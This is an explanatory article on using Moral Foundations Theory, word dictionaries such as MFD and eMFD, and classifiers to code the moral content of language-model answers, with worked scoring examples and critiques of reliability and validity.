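# Moral Foundations Theory and its rivals as schemes for coding what language models write

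## Moral foundations and what it means to code a text

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) is the social psychology theory that moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed it in the 2000s to explain why moral views differ between cultures and, later, between political camps. Researchers have since also applied its categories to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask a model a moral question, label the answer with the foundations that appear in it, and treat the labels as evidence of the model's values.

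Social scientists call this kind of labelling "coding". A coding scheme is a set of categories with rules for assigning them to pieces of text. The coder may be a person, a word-counting program, a trained classifier or another language model. MFT supplies the best-known scheme for moral content, though rival theories supply others.

### From an answer to a profile

Suppose a hospital clerk asks a model whether to tell a newspaper that the hospital has been hiding infections. The model produces this answer:

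> Hospital rules forbid talking to the press, and your team may feel betrayed. But patients could be hurt if you stay silent, so go to the reporter.

The coder first has to choose a unit. A coder who works word by word might code "rules" as authority, "betrayed" as loyalty and "hurt" as care, which makes care one third of the moral vocabulary. If the unit is the sentence, the first sentence is coded as authority and loyalty and the second as care, so care appears in half of the units. A coder who treats the whole answer as the unit, and looks for the consideration that decides the advice, records only care.

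The last step is to add up the labels over hundreds of answers and divide by the number of units. This gives a profile of the model, such as care in 60% of its answers, fairness in 35% and authority in 10%. The profile also depends on choices made in this step. Pooling all the words gives long answers more weight than short ones, while averaging answer by answer weights them equally. Dividing by all words, rather than only moral words, makes a model that rarely moralizes score low on every foundation.

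### The foundations

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern study of moral development in the 1960s, held that morality comes down to justice. Carol Gilligan objected that care for others is a separate source of morality. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, drawing on research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, added two more moral languages, one of duty and community and one of purity and the divine. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Haidt and Joseph tried to bring such accounts together with evolutionary biology. They compared morality to cuisine, which varies enormously but always has to please a tongue with the same few kinds of receptor. So they searched for concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world and that already had an evolutionary explanation, such as caring for helpless offspring or detecting cheats. Loyalty joined their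 list later, as the fifth foundation (Landy and Bartels, 2018, *A Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*).

The table lists the five foundations and liberty, a candidate foundation proposed later. The examples are condensed versions of short scenarios that Kirgis (2025) gave to language models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*.

| Foundation | What it covers | An act that violates it |
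|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering, and protection of the vulnerable | A teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | Cheating, reciprocity, just treatment | A student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group, team or nation | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate superiors and to tradition | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders |
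| Sanctity | Avoidance of bodily and spiritual contamination | A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it |
| Liberty | Freedom from coercion and domination | A man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party |

The names vary. Before 2012 the theory's founders wrote harm/care, fairness/reciprocity, ingroup/loyalty, authority/respect and purity/sanctity, and many researchers still say "purity" for sanctity.

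In Moral Foundations Theory, a foundation is a piece of psychology. Graham and colleagues describe it as part of an innate "first draft" of the moral mind, which a child's culture then edits, and they hold that quick intuitions generally come before reasoning. A coder can use the categories to label model outputs without accepting any of this, but the psychology does affect how wide each category is. Care evolved to respond to human distress, but baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too, and the theory's founders list immigration among the current triggers of sanctity. If the coding rule is only "label concerns about sanctity", the coder has to guess whether an answer about border policy belongs there.

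Liberty entered the theory through work on American libertarians. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) used responses from a website where 11,994 visitors had described themselves as libertarian, and added questions on economic and lifestyle liberty to the usual questions on the five foundations. When they grouped respondents by their answers, one cluster, about 60% libertarian, had the lowest averages on all five original foundations (0.65 for purity, 2.21 for harm) and the highest on both kinds of liberty (4.24 economic, 4.67 lifestyle). Under the five-category scheme alone, these people would have seemed to have few moral concerns. A language model can be misread in the same way if its answers rely on a concern that the scheme lacks. Landy and Bartels noted in 2018 that researchers had tested liberty less than the other foundations.

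The most recent revision, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), splits fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns reward according to merit or contribution. It keeps the other four foundations and does not include liberty. Two studies that both report "six moral foundations" may therefore be using different lists.

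The founders don't present the list as final. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, also allow that other taxonomies can organize the same material, and that one must say what a taxonomy is for before picking the best one. That is a sensible way to approach coding schemes generally.

### Individualizing and binding foundations

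In the same paper, Graham, Haidt and Nosek sorted the five foundations into two sets. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals and their rights. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, because they tie people into groups, roles and duties.

The division matters for model studies because it is linked to politics. In the first of their four studies, 1,613 adults rated how relevant various considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. Conservatives rated individualizing concerns as somewhat less relevant than liberals did, and binding concerns as more relevant. Liberals rated individualizing concerns well above binding ones, while strong conservatives rated the two about equally.

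A profile heavy on care and fairness is thus weaker evidence of a liberal slant than it may seem. People across the political spectrum rated these individualizing concerns as very relevant. Liberals differed in giving low weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and a coder can see that only if the questions give those three a fair chance to come up. For example, a model asked a hundred questions about bullying will have a profile that is mostly care.

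Later research supports the general pattern with some reservations. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, in *Moral foundations and political orientation* (2021), pooled studies that had used the standard questionnaire and asked participants to place themselves politically. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the analysis supported some basic moral differences between political camps but cast doubt on some influential earlier conclusions. Castilla-Estévez observes in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* that the pooled samples came mainly from the United States. Graham, Haidt and Nosek themselves warned against equating "binding" with "right-wing" everywhere, since socialist movements have often put the group first and right-wing libertarians put the individual first.

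A single "fairness" label combines equality and proportionality, which lean in opposite political directions. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that, on the revised questionnaire, liberals valued care and equality more, while conservatives scored higher on proportionality and the three binding foundations. With a single label, an answer defending higher pay for harder work and one defending equal pay for everyone would count towards the same total.

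### Topic, reason and held value

A label may record a text's topic, meaning the moral concerns the text mentions, or its reason, meaning the concern it gives in support of its conclusion. The coder may also intend the label to record a value that the author holds.

The first sentence of the answer to the hospital clerk is about authority and loyalty, so both belong among the topics. But the answer mentions them only to override them, and the reason it gives for going to the reporter is care for patients. A researcher needs more than this one answer to identify the held value. The researcher could change the clerk's question so that publicity would hurt patients by frightening them away from treatment they need. If the model still recommends the newspaper, care for patients can't be what drives the advice, even though the first answer gave it as the reason. A standing preference for disclosure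 fits the two answers better, and a coder might file that under fairness. The topics would then be labeled authority and loyalty, the reason care, and the held value fairness.

Whether a language model holds values in the way a person does is contestable, but researchers can use a thinner definition without settling that question. In this sense, a model holds a value if, across many questions and wordings, its advice changes when considerations relevant to that value change and stays the same when irrelevant details change. A single answer can show a topic or a reason, but only a pattern of answers can show a held value. Even then, the pattern may result from the prompt. For example, a model instructed to argue like a conservative preacher will make many appeals to sanctity.

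The gap between topic and endorsement can change a study's result. In another of their 2009 studies, Graham and colleagues compared 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, the most liberal American denomination they could identify, with 34 from Southern Baptist ones. They first counted words and found that loyalty words made up 0.52% of the liberal sermons and 0.22% of the conservative ones, the reverse of what they had predicted. Raters who did not know where the passages came from then read the most telling words in context and scored each passage 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it and 0 if it was unclear. On this measure, the conservative sermons scored higher on loyalty, 0.44 to 0.26. The liberal preachers had used words such as "group" and "individual" more often, but often to praise independence from the group. Similarly, one Unitarian told the congregation not to let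 any church or government authority dictate their beliefs, a sentence that adds to the count for authority while rejecting it.

Reading in context let the researchers tell whether a text endorsed a value or only discussed it. It is fairly safe to infer that a preacher holds the values a sermon endorses, because preachers normally speak in earnest to congregations that share their outlook. The same inference is much less safe with a chatbot, whose answer depends heavily on how the user framed the request.

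### What the questionnaires and vignettes ask

Psychologists who study people usually ask them directly what they endorse instead of coding text. Three instruments recur in work on language models.

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items in two halves, both rated on six-point scales. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, for instance whether some people were treated differently from others (fairness). In the second, they rate how much they agree with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even when nobody is harmed (sanctity).

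For the revised version, the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the consistency of the scores and confused some researchers. Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). There are six statements each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes are more concrete. Each is a single sentence that begins "You see" and describes someone violating one foundation and, as far as possible, no other. Respondents rate how wrong the act is on a five-point scale. A control set describes behaviour that is odd but not wrong, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

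Kirgis asked models from six companies to rate the act in each of 116 vignettes and let them add a comment after the rating. Kirgis then scored each comment by how close its words were to the vocabulary of each moral foundation. The rating is closer to a measure of what the model values, because it shows how severely the model judges the act. Any comment on the mocked amputee is likely to contain words about cruelty, even if the model judges the act mildly, so the vocabulary score tells us more about the topic.

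### Reliability, validity and accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. In coding, it usually means that two coders, working apart, assign the same labels. Raw agreement overstates reliability when a category is rare. If each coder marks 10% of sentences as "care" at random, they will still agree on 82%, because both leave most sentences unmarked (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Researchers therefore often report a figure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the same coders agreed on 91% of sentences instead, their kappa would be only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The raters of the sermons reached a reliability of .79.

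Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. High reliability does not guarantee it. Two coders who file every mention of the police under "authority" will agree perfectly, but they will have measured a topic rather than a value. One way to test construct validity is to check whether scores correlate as the theory predicts. Kirgis checked whether models that scored high on one foundation also scored high on the foundations the theory groups with it. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated with one another, as predicted. Care and fairness were not strongly correlated, and care correlated with authority and sanctity, which the theory gives no reason to expect. These results offer partial support at best, and psychologists have raised doubts about the theory's structure in people too.

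Most moral coding is multi-label, meaning that a text may receive no category, one or several. A coder could label the clerk's answer as authority, loyalty and care at once. In practice the coder makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each foundation, and researchers can score each decision against human labels.

The commonest score is F1. Say that human coders found loyalty in 20 of 100 answers, and that a classifier marks 25 answers as loyalty, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

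F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy would be 85%, but a program that never assigned loyalty to anything would have an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of zero.

AUC (the area under a curve that plots true detections against false alarms) applies to classifiers that give each text a score rather than a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a classifier for loyalty might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two answers that invoke it, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that don't. Pairing each true case with each false one gives six pairs, and the true case scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

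Unlike AUC, F1 depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off between yes and no. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier marks the answers at 0.9 and 0.6, one correctly and one wrongly, and its F1 is 0.5. If the researcher lowers the cut-off to 0.35, the classifier also correctly marks the answer at 0.4, and F1 rises to 0.8 even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. Both measures are calculated by taking the human labels as correct. If the people who made those labels were recording topics, an F1 of 0.9 means that the classifier is good at finding topics.

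## Scoring text with the moral foundations dictionaries

A moral foundations dictionary is a list of words, each tied to one or more foundations. A program looks up every word of a text in the list and turns the matches into scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. This takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone check which words produced a score, so researchers still use dictionaries on text written by language models. Trained classifiers and prompted models are now alternatives, and *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares them with dictionaries.

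### The two expert-made dictionaries

Graham, Haidt and Nosek made the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), a word list, for their 2009 study of sermons. Graham and five research assistants used thesauruses and conversations with colleagues to gather as many synonyms, antonyms and associations as they could for each foundation. Graham and Haidt then removed words that seemed too remote from the foundation or whose main meaning isn't moral. They removed "just", for example, because it more often means "only" than "fair". They finished the list before reading the sermons.

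The MFD contains 295 words and word stems. The stem "nation", for example, also matches "national" and "nationalistic". Some entries represent upholding a foundation ("kindness", "obey") and others violating it ("hurt", "betray"). Researchers call these virtue and vice words. The 295 entries average 59 for each of the five foundations, so the often-quoted figure of about 32 words per foundation is closer to the length of a single virtue or vice list.

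The theory's website offers the dictionary on its *other materials* page for use with LIWC, a word-counting program common in psychology. LIWC reports the percentage of a text's words that appear on each foundation's virtue and vice lists. For example, a 200-word text with three authority-virtue words scores 1.5% on that list.

MFD 2.0, which Jeremy Frimer released with Graham, Haidt and others in 2017, works the same way with longer lists. Its makers started from hand-picked words and added others close to them in meaning. The version packaged for the statistics language R, quanteda.dictionaries' *data_dictionary_MFD* (2023), has ten lists, and its documentation includes the makers' advice to use MFD 2.0 instead of the first version. Provalis Research, a software vendor, puts the size at more than 200 words per foundation in its *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*. The usual figure is about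 210, which is probably again the average per list and would make about 2,100 words in all.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), a study of how language models affect writing, gives examples from these lists. "Respect", "obey" and "honor" are authority-virtue words, "loyalty" and "allegiance" are loyalty-virtue words, and "harm", "threatens" and "injured" are care-vice words. A text full of warnings against harm therefore scores high on care vice, so the list's name can be misleading.

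### The crowd-sourced dictionary

"The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)" objects to letting a handful of experts decide which words are moral. It argues that a dictionary should record what ordinary readers react to, because Moral Foundations Theory treats moral judgments as fast intuitions. The project recruited 854 people in the United States and gave each of them a set of news articles, with one randomly chosen foundation to look for in each article. The annotators highlighted every passage that seemed to them to reflect that foundation. Of the recruits, 557 finished the task, and the cleaned data contained 36,011 highlights from 991 articles.

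Each word then received a weight for each foundation:

weight = (times annotators looking for the foundation highlighted the word) / (times annotators looking for the foundation saw the word)

In the makers' example, annotators looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, so its care weight is 0.8. The word gets a weight for each of the other four foundations in the same way. The makers kept only words that appeared in at least five highlights for some foundation and that annotators had seen at least ten times for each foundation they were assigned. This left 3,270 words.

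A highlight had to be at least three words long, and every content word in it counted toward the foundation the annotator was looking for. If an annotator looking for care highlighted "flood victims waited for the governor", "governor" gained some care weight along with "victims". The eMFD therefore includes many ordinary words, with modest weights on all five foundations. The weights also reflect what was in the news between November 2016 and January 2017. The original MFD's expert word list still had some influence, because the eMFD's makers first removed every article that contained none of its words.

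The eMFD gives each word a separate sentiment score for each foundation instead of sorting words into virtue and vice lists. Its makers used a rule-based program to rate the tone of every highlight from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), then averaged the tone of all the highlights in which a word appeared. A word's sentiment score therefore reflects its context in those news articles. For researchers who want old-style lists, the makers also published a reduced version of 689 words, each assigned to one foundation as virtue or vice.

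To score a text, the accompanying software drops function words such as "the", looks up the remaining words in the dictionary, and averages each of the five weights and five sentiment scores over the words that matched.

Whether crowd labels are better than expert labels depends on what the scores are for. The eMFD's developers cite earlier experiments in which extensive training did not make coders of moral content more reliable or more valid. But if untrained readers supply the labels, a category means whatever those readers took it to mean. Among the words with high sanctity weights, the developers found words about sexual violence, racism and exploitation, a good part of which many psychologists would put under care or fairness. The eMFD therefore suits a researcher who wants to know what American newspaper readers would notice in a model's answer better than one who wants to test a claim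 about sanctity as the theory defines it.

Translation adds another difficulty. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies the eMFD to moral reasoning that models produced in several languages. After the dictionary was machine-translated and then translated back into English, native speakers checked the doubtful entries. These checks can catch mistranslations, but they don't show whether readers in another country would have highlighted the translated word as often as Americans highlighted the original.

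### One sentence scored both ways

Suppose a model gives a hospital worker this advice:

> Respect your colleagues, but loyalty is no reason to hide harm to the injured.

The sentence has 14 words. Suppose four of them are on the MFD 2.0 lists: "respect" (authority virtue), "loyalty" (loyalty virtue), and "harm" and "injured" (care vice). Care then scores 2/14, or 14.3%, and authority and loyalty each score 1/14, or 7.1%. Fairness and sanctity score zero.

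For the eMFD, suppose that "hide" matches as well. **The weights in this table are invented** to show the calculation.

| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| loyalty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| hide | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| harm | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| injured | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
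| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.13** | **0.16** | **0.15** | **0.11** |

Care scores highest under both methods, but the eMFD profile is much flatter. Its scores for fairness and sanctity are not far below the others, although the sentence contains no obvious word for either. A researcher who labels each text by the foundation with the highest average would code this one as care, by a margin of 0.04 over loyalty. Both methods also score the sentence for loyalty, even though it mentions loyalty only to set it aside.

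A 400-word answer about organizing a spreadsheet might contain only one matched word, "harm", in the remark that it does no harm to keep a backup. With only one word to average, the answer's care score is the weight of "harm", 0.40, which is twice the score of the advice about injured people. By the MFD 2.0 count, the spreadsheet answer scores 1/400, or 0.25%, while the advice scores 14.3%. A list as long as the eMFD will usually match more than one word in 400, but the same distortion occurs on a smaller scale whenever there are few matches.

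The remedy is to account for how many words matched. The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, publishes the number of eMFD matches in each article and suggests dividing it by the article's word count to get the density of moral words. Multiplying the average weight by this density gives 0.20 × 5/14 = 0.071 for the hospital sentence and 0.40 × 1/400 = 0.001 for the spreadsheet answer, which is a much more sensible comparison.

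Averaging can also lower the scores of long answers. Suppose the model adds a paragraph of practical steps to its advice to the hospital worker, and the paragraph contains fifteen matched words with a care weight of 0.10 each. The care score falls from 0.20 to (1.00 + 1.50)/20 = 0.125, although the original advice hasn't changed. If one model tends to add such paragraphs and another doesn't, their eMFD scores will differ because of style.

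### How far the dictionaries agree

The eMFD was compared with the older lists on 1,985 news articles that had been kept out of the annotation task. If the dictionaries measure the same thing, an article that scores high on loyalty with one should score high with another. The correlations between eMFD and MFD 2.0 scores for the same foundation were as follows.

| Foundation | With the MFD 2.0 virtue list | With the MFD 2.0 vice list |
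|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Sanctity | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The eMFD's makers took these figures as a sign that it picks up some of the same moral signal as the older dictionary, since the strongest correlations were between matching foundations. Somewhat lower correlations are also to be expected because one eMFD score covers both virtue and vice, while the older dictionary scores them separately. Still, a correlation of 0.16 means that the two scores share less than 3% of their variation, and a correlation of 0.62 means they share only 38%. Two research teams could therefore score the same model outputs for "loyalty" with different dictionaries and rank the models quite differently.

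The makers also tested whether the scores predict how often people share an article on Facebook, on the grounds that moral content encourages sharing. Among 1,607 articles, the eMFD scores explained 2.9% of the variance in (log-transformed) share counts, compared with 0.8% for the original MFD and 0.7% for MFD 2.0. The claim of a fourfold improvement is based on these figures, and it is reasonable as a comparison between dictionaries. But over 97% of the variance remained unexplained, and sharing depends on the readers, so the result is weak evidence of the values of whoever wrote the article.

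The correlations with news topics are more useful for judging validity. Care scores on the eMFD correlated with the topics of killing (0.36) and wounding (0.28). The eMFD's makers count the stronger correlation with killing in its favour, because the care-vice scores of the older lists correlated about equally with both topics, between 0.37 and 0.40. Both sets of results are evidence that the dictionaries detect topics, since a report of a massacre will contain care words whatever its author thinks.

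Scores from all three dictionaries showed broadly similar differences between news outlets, with more loyalty and authority language in the right-wing Breitbart and more care and fairness language in the left-leaning Huffington Post. The contrast was clearest with the eMFD. The choice of stories may again account for some of the difference.

### The sermon study and its replication

The best-known result from a moral foundations dictionary comes from the study of sermons for which Graham, Haidt and Nosek made the MFD. They had first tried the convention speeches of Republican and Democratic candidates, but these were so full of policy proposals and appeals to the political centre that a simple word count couldn't extract any distinctive moral content. Sermons suited the method better because preachers tell a like-minded congregation how to live. Ordinary chatbot answers offer practical steps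 and rarely take sides, so they probably have more in common with the convention speeches.

The raw counts fitted the theory for every foundation except loyalty, and reading the words in context reversed the loyalty result. The table adds the other four foundations. The ratings again run from −1 to 1 and cover all 3,281 uses of the 23 words and stems that contributed most to the differences between the two churches.

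| Foundation | Share of words, liberal | Share of words, conservative | Rating in context, liberal | Rating in context, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

In context, all five foundations fitted the theory, but the care row shows that counts can depend heavily on circumstances. Only two of the 23 entries belonged to care, "war" and the stem of "violence". The Unitarians used "war" 78 times, mostly about the war in Iraq, which was under way when they gave most of these sermons. The Baptists used it 18 times, never about Iraq, and tended to mean a war between heaven and hell. Part of the difference in "care" therefore came from how much the preachers talked about current events.

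Haidt ran into a similar problem in 2012, when his blog post *Which party owns which words?* compared how often the two American parties used certain words in Congress. "Authority" showed no difference, and many of its uses had nothing to do with deference, such as when a speaker mentioned that Congress had delegated authority to the government of Washington, D.C. Haidt had originally chosen "respect" as the second word for the authority foundation, and it leaned Democratic. After a reader objected that liberals often call for respect for people's dignity, Haidt replaced it with "obedience", which leaned Republican, as the theory predicts. The objection was good, but changing the word after seeing the result makes the test much less convincing. "Respect" is still on the authority list of MFD 2.0, and language models often tell users to respect one another's feelings and boundaries.

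The sermon result has not held up well as a finding about word use. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, reported two large replications in religious settings and six extensions to politics, the media and organizations. On average, 30% of attempts to reproduce the original effects succeeded, and the effects were 38 times smaller than the originals. Frimer then pooled 303,680 texts. Conservatives used slightly more sanctity words (a correlation of 0.14) and authority words (0.05) than liberals, and slightly fewer loyalty words (−0.08). Use of care and fairness words did not differ reliably. The largest of these correlations, for sanctity, corresponds to about 2% of the variation in the use of those words.

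The loyalty result is in the same direction as the raw count of 2009, which had contradicted the theory. Frimer's figures measure word use, so they don't show what readers would have found in context.

Sampling may help to explain why the original differences were so large. *Natural Language Analyses Reveal Religious Niches in 24,479 American Sermons* used dictionaries, among other methods, to compare 4,925 churches in six denominations. Most of the variation was between individual churches rather than between denominations. The results from a sample of 103 sermons could therefore have depended a good deal on which churches were in it.

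Questionnaires find that liberals and conservatives have different moral concerns, in far larger samples than the sermon study had. So Frimer's results are more likely to mean that word frequency is a weak sign of what people value than that the two groups have the same concerns. If word frequency is a weak sign, similar word profiles can't show that two language models have similar values, and a modest difference between profiles may come from the subjects the models were asked about.

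### Do moral words track moral concerns?

A more direct test is to check whether people's everyday language reflects the moral concerns they report on a questionnaire. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, did this with the Facebook status updates of 2,688 people who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Using a dictionary of moral words, they found that people who used more virtue words reported stronger concerns about care and purity, while those who used more vice words reported weaker concern about authority. Adding virtue and vice words together, as many studies do, would obscure these differences.

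The team's fuller paper, *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), applies a range of language-processing methods to 107,798 updates from 2,691 people, about 40 per person. How well the updates predicted people's questionnaire scores depended heavily on the moral concern. They predicted 21% of the variation in scores for purity but only 4% for fairness, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.46 and 0.20.

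Words outside the moral vocabulary were also useful, because each concern went with its own pattern of social, emotional and relational language. Someone who cares about purity may write more about church and family without ever using the word "pure", and a list of moral words will miss that.

*MFTCXplain* (2025), which presents a dataset for testing the moral reasoning of language models, cites this work as a reason to question dictionaries. Findings based on the MFD rely on the assumption that people who use more moral words are more concerned with morality, but the link turned out to be inconsistent across foundations. The low figure for fairness is a particular problem for model studies, because fairness is one of the two foundations that researchers most often report as prominent in models. A model's fairness score might reflect its values better than a person's score reflects theirs,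 but this would need to be checked.

### A test on 2,700 model justifications

At least one study has tested the dictionaries directly on text from language models. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, five times each. The models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek that newer ones have since replaced. Each time, the model rated how wrong the act was and justified the rating in one sentence, which produced 2,700 justifications in total. Each vignette is written to violate one foundation, so the researchers could check the dictionaries' results against the intended foundation.

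They coded the justifications in three ways:

- A keyword dictionary of their own assigned each sentence to the foundation with the most matching words. It agreed with the key in 56.0% of cases.
- The eMFD assigned each sentence to the foundation with the highest average weight. It agreed in 56.7% of cases.
- A combined method kept the keyword label for 1,903 "easy" cases and used a simple trained classifier for the other 797. The reported agreement was 88.1%.

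Random guessing among six categories would be right about 17% of the time, so both dictionaries clearly did better than chance, but their labels still differed from the key in over four cases out of ten. The eMFD was at a particular disadvantage because the vignettes include violations of liberty and the published eMFD has no liberty weights. Its developers also advise caution with very short texts, because few words are likely to match.

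The 88.1% accuracy includes 1,903 "easy" cases that were correct by construction. A case was "easy" if its keyword label matched the vignette's intended foundation, so the researchers used the answer key to decide which labels to keep. An accuracy of 88.1% on 2,700 cases means about 2,379 correct answers. Subtracting the 1,903 leaves about 476 correct among the 797 cases that the classifier had to decide, or just under 60%. That is not a bad result, since keywords had failed on these cases, but it is the only part of the 88.1% that measures how well the method works without the answer key. Real conversations have no answer key, so nobody could separate the easy cases from the hard ones this way.

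The numbers are also inconsistent. If keywords agreed with the key in 56.0% of 2,700 cases, there should be 1,512 easy cases, but the reported number is 1,903, which would be 70.5%. Perhaps the easy set also included cases that only the eMFD got right, but Oliver and colleagues define it by the keyword labels alone. If 1,512 is correct, the classifier was right in 867 of the remaining 1,188 cases, or 73%.

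The results for the combined method conflict in another way. The overall accuracy is reported as 88.1%, but the accuracies for the six models run from 61.8% to 76.4% and average 69.5%. The overall figure should equal that average, because each model contributed the same number of justifications. The paper also reports recall for each foundation, the share of that foundation's cases that the method labeled correctly, as between 88.8% and 94.2%. It attributes the gap between recall and overall accuracy to small errors accumulating across categories. That can't be right when every text gets exactly one label, because overall accuracy is then the average of the recall figures, weighted by the number of cases, and can't fall below the lowest of them. For these reasons, the 88.1% should not be cited as the accuracy of dictionary-based coding. The 56.7% for the eMFD is a better guide because it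 doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted the cases.

Even that figure mixes two kinds of disagreement. In one vignette, meant to violate loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. If a model explains that the joke could damage the company and hurt people's jobs, a dictionary may well label the sentence as care. That label would fairly describe the reason given, but it would still count as an error under the answer key. In a second set of recall figures, broken down by model, the averages were 45.8% for loyalty and 32.3% for sanctity, against 81.8% for care and fairness together. Either the models often justified their verdicts on loyalty and sanctity in other terms, which would be a finding about models, or the coding method often missed loyalty and sanctity when they were there, a flaw that would make any model look less concerned with the binding foundations.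 Distinguishing between these explanations would require reading the sentences.

### Where word scores go wrong on model text

Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that the eMFD fails on negation, idioms and specialist terms. Negation matters a great deal in moral reasoning, because so much of it concerns harm that did not happen. Consider two verdicts on the man who has sex with a frozen chicken and then cooks it:

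> It is wrong, even though nobody is harmed.

> It is not wrong, because nobody is harmed.

The first sentence treats the absence of harm as irrelevant and presumably rests on sanctity. The second makes harm the only criterion. A dictionary that matches "harmed" gives both the same care score, and neither contains a sanctity word. The eMFD's sentiment scores don't help, because they were set in advance from the tone of old news articles. Many programs also delete "not", along with "the" and "of", before looking up any words.

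Quoted views are a second source of error. A chatbot asked about a controversial topic will often explain that some people regard a practice as a violation of something sacred, while others see it as a matter of equality. These words all count towards the model's profile, even if it goes on to recommend something on different grounds. The eMFD's software has an optional mode that analyses grammar and records, for example, who condemned whom in "The United States condemned North Korea". That may help with news reports, but it works on named people, organizations and countries, and it doesn't separate reported views from endorsed ones. A model may also repeat the user's vocabulary, so a user who asks about "betraying" a friend is likely to get loyalty words back.

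Stock phrases can also raise a model's care score. Models that decline a request often explain that the answer could cause harm, and they attach similar warnings to answers about medicines or chemicals. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers of 150 words each, and 20 of them include a standard warning with two care-vice words, such as "harm" and "injured". Those warnings add 40 care words to a total of 15,000, or 0.27%. In the Baptist sermons, all the care words together came to 0.26%. Stock warnings alone could therefore give a model about the same rate of care words as the sermons, and a model that refuses more often would look more caring.

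A researcher can easily check some of this by deleting the standard warnings, scoring the answers again and seeing whether the ranking of the models changes. It also helps to find which words produce the difference between two models and read a sample of them in context, as Graham, Haidt and Nosek did with the sermons. If most of the fairness score comes from "that's a fair question", the researcher should drop "fair", as was done with "just".

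## Classifiers and prompted language models as coders

A dictionary can't score a word that is missing from its list, and it gives "harm" the same score in a threat and in a reassurance. Embedding methods ease the first problem by estimating the moral content of almost any word. Trained classifiers and prompted language models also use context. Researchers judge all these methods by how well they reproduce the labels of human coders, who often disagree.

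### Moral axes in a vector space

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of often 300 numbers that a program derives from the words that tend to appear nearby in a large body of text. The numbers work as coordinates, and words with related meanings lie close together. The simplest way to score a text for care is to average the vectors of a few care words, do the same for the words in the text, and measure the angle between the two averages. This can do worse than counting words. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* and got an AUC between 0.51 and 0.59, barely better than guessing.

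One weakness is that the average of the harm words usually doesn't lie opposite the average of the care words. A method called SemAxis therefore draws a line from vice to virtue:

m = (average vector of the virtue words) − (average vector of the vice words)

The score of a word with vector w is the cosine of the angle between w and this axis:

cos θ = (w · m) / (|w| |m|)

It runs from −1 at the vice end to 1 at the virtue end, and words unrelated to the foundation score near 0.

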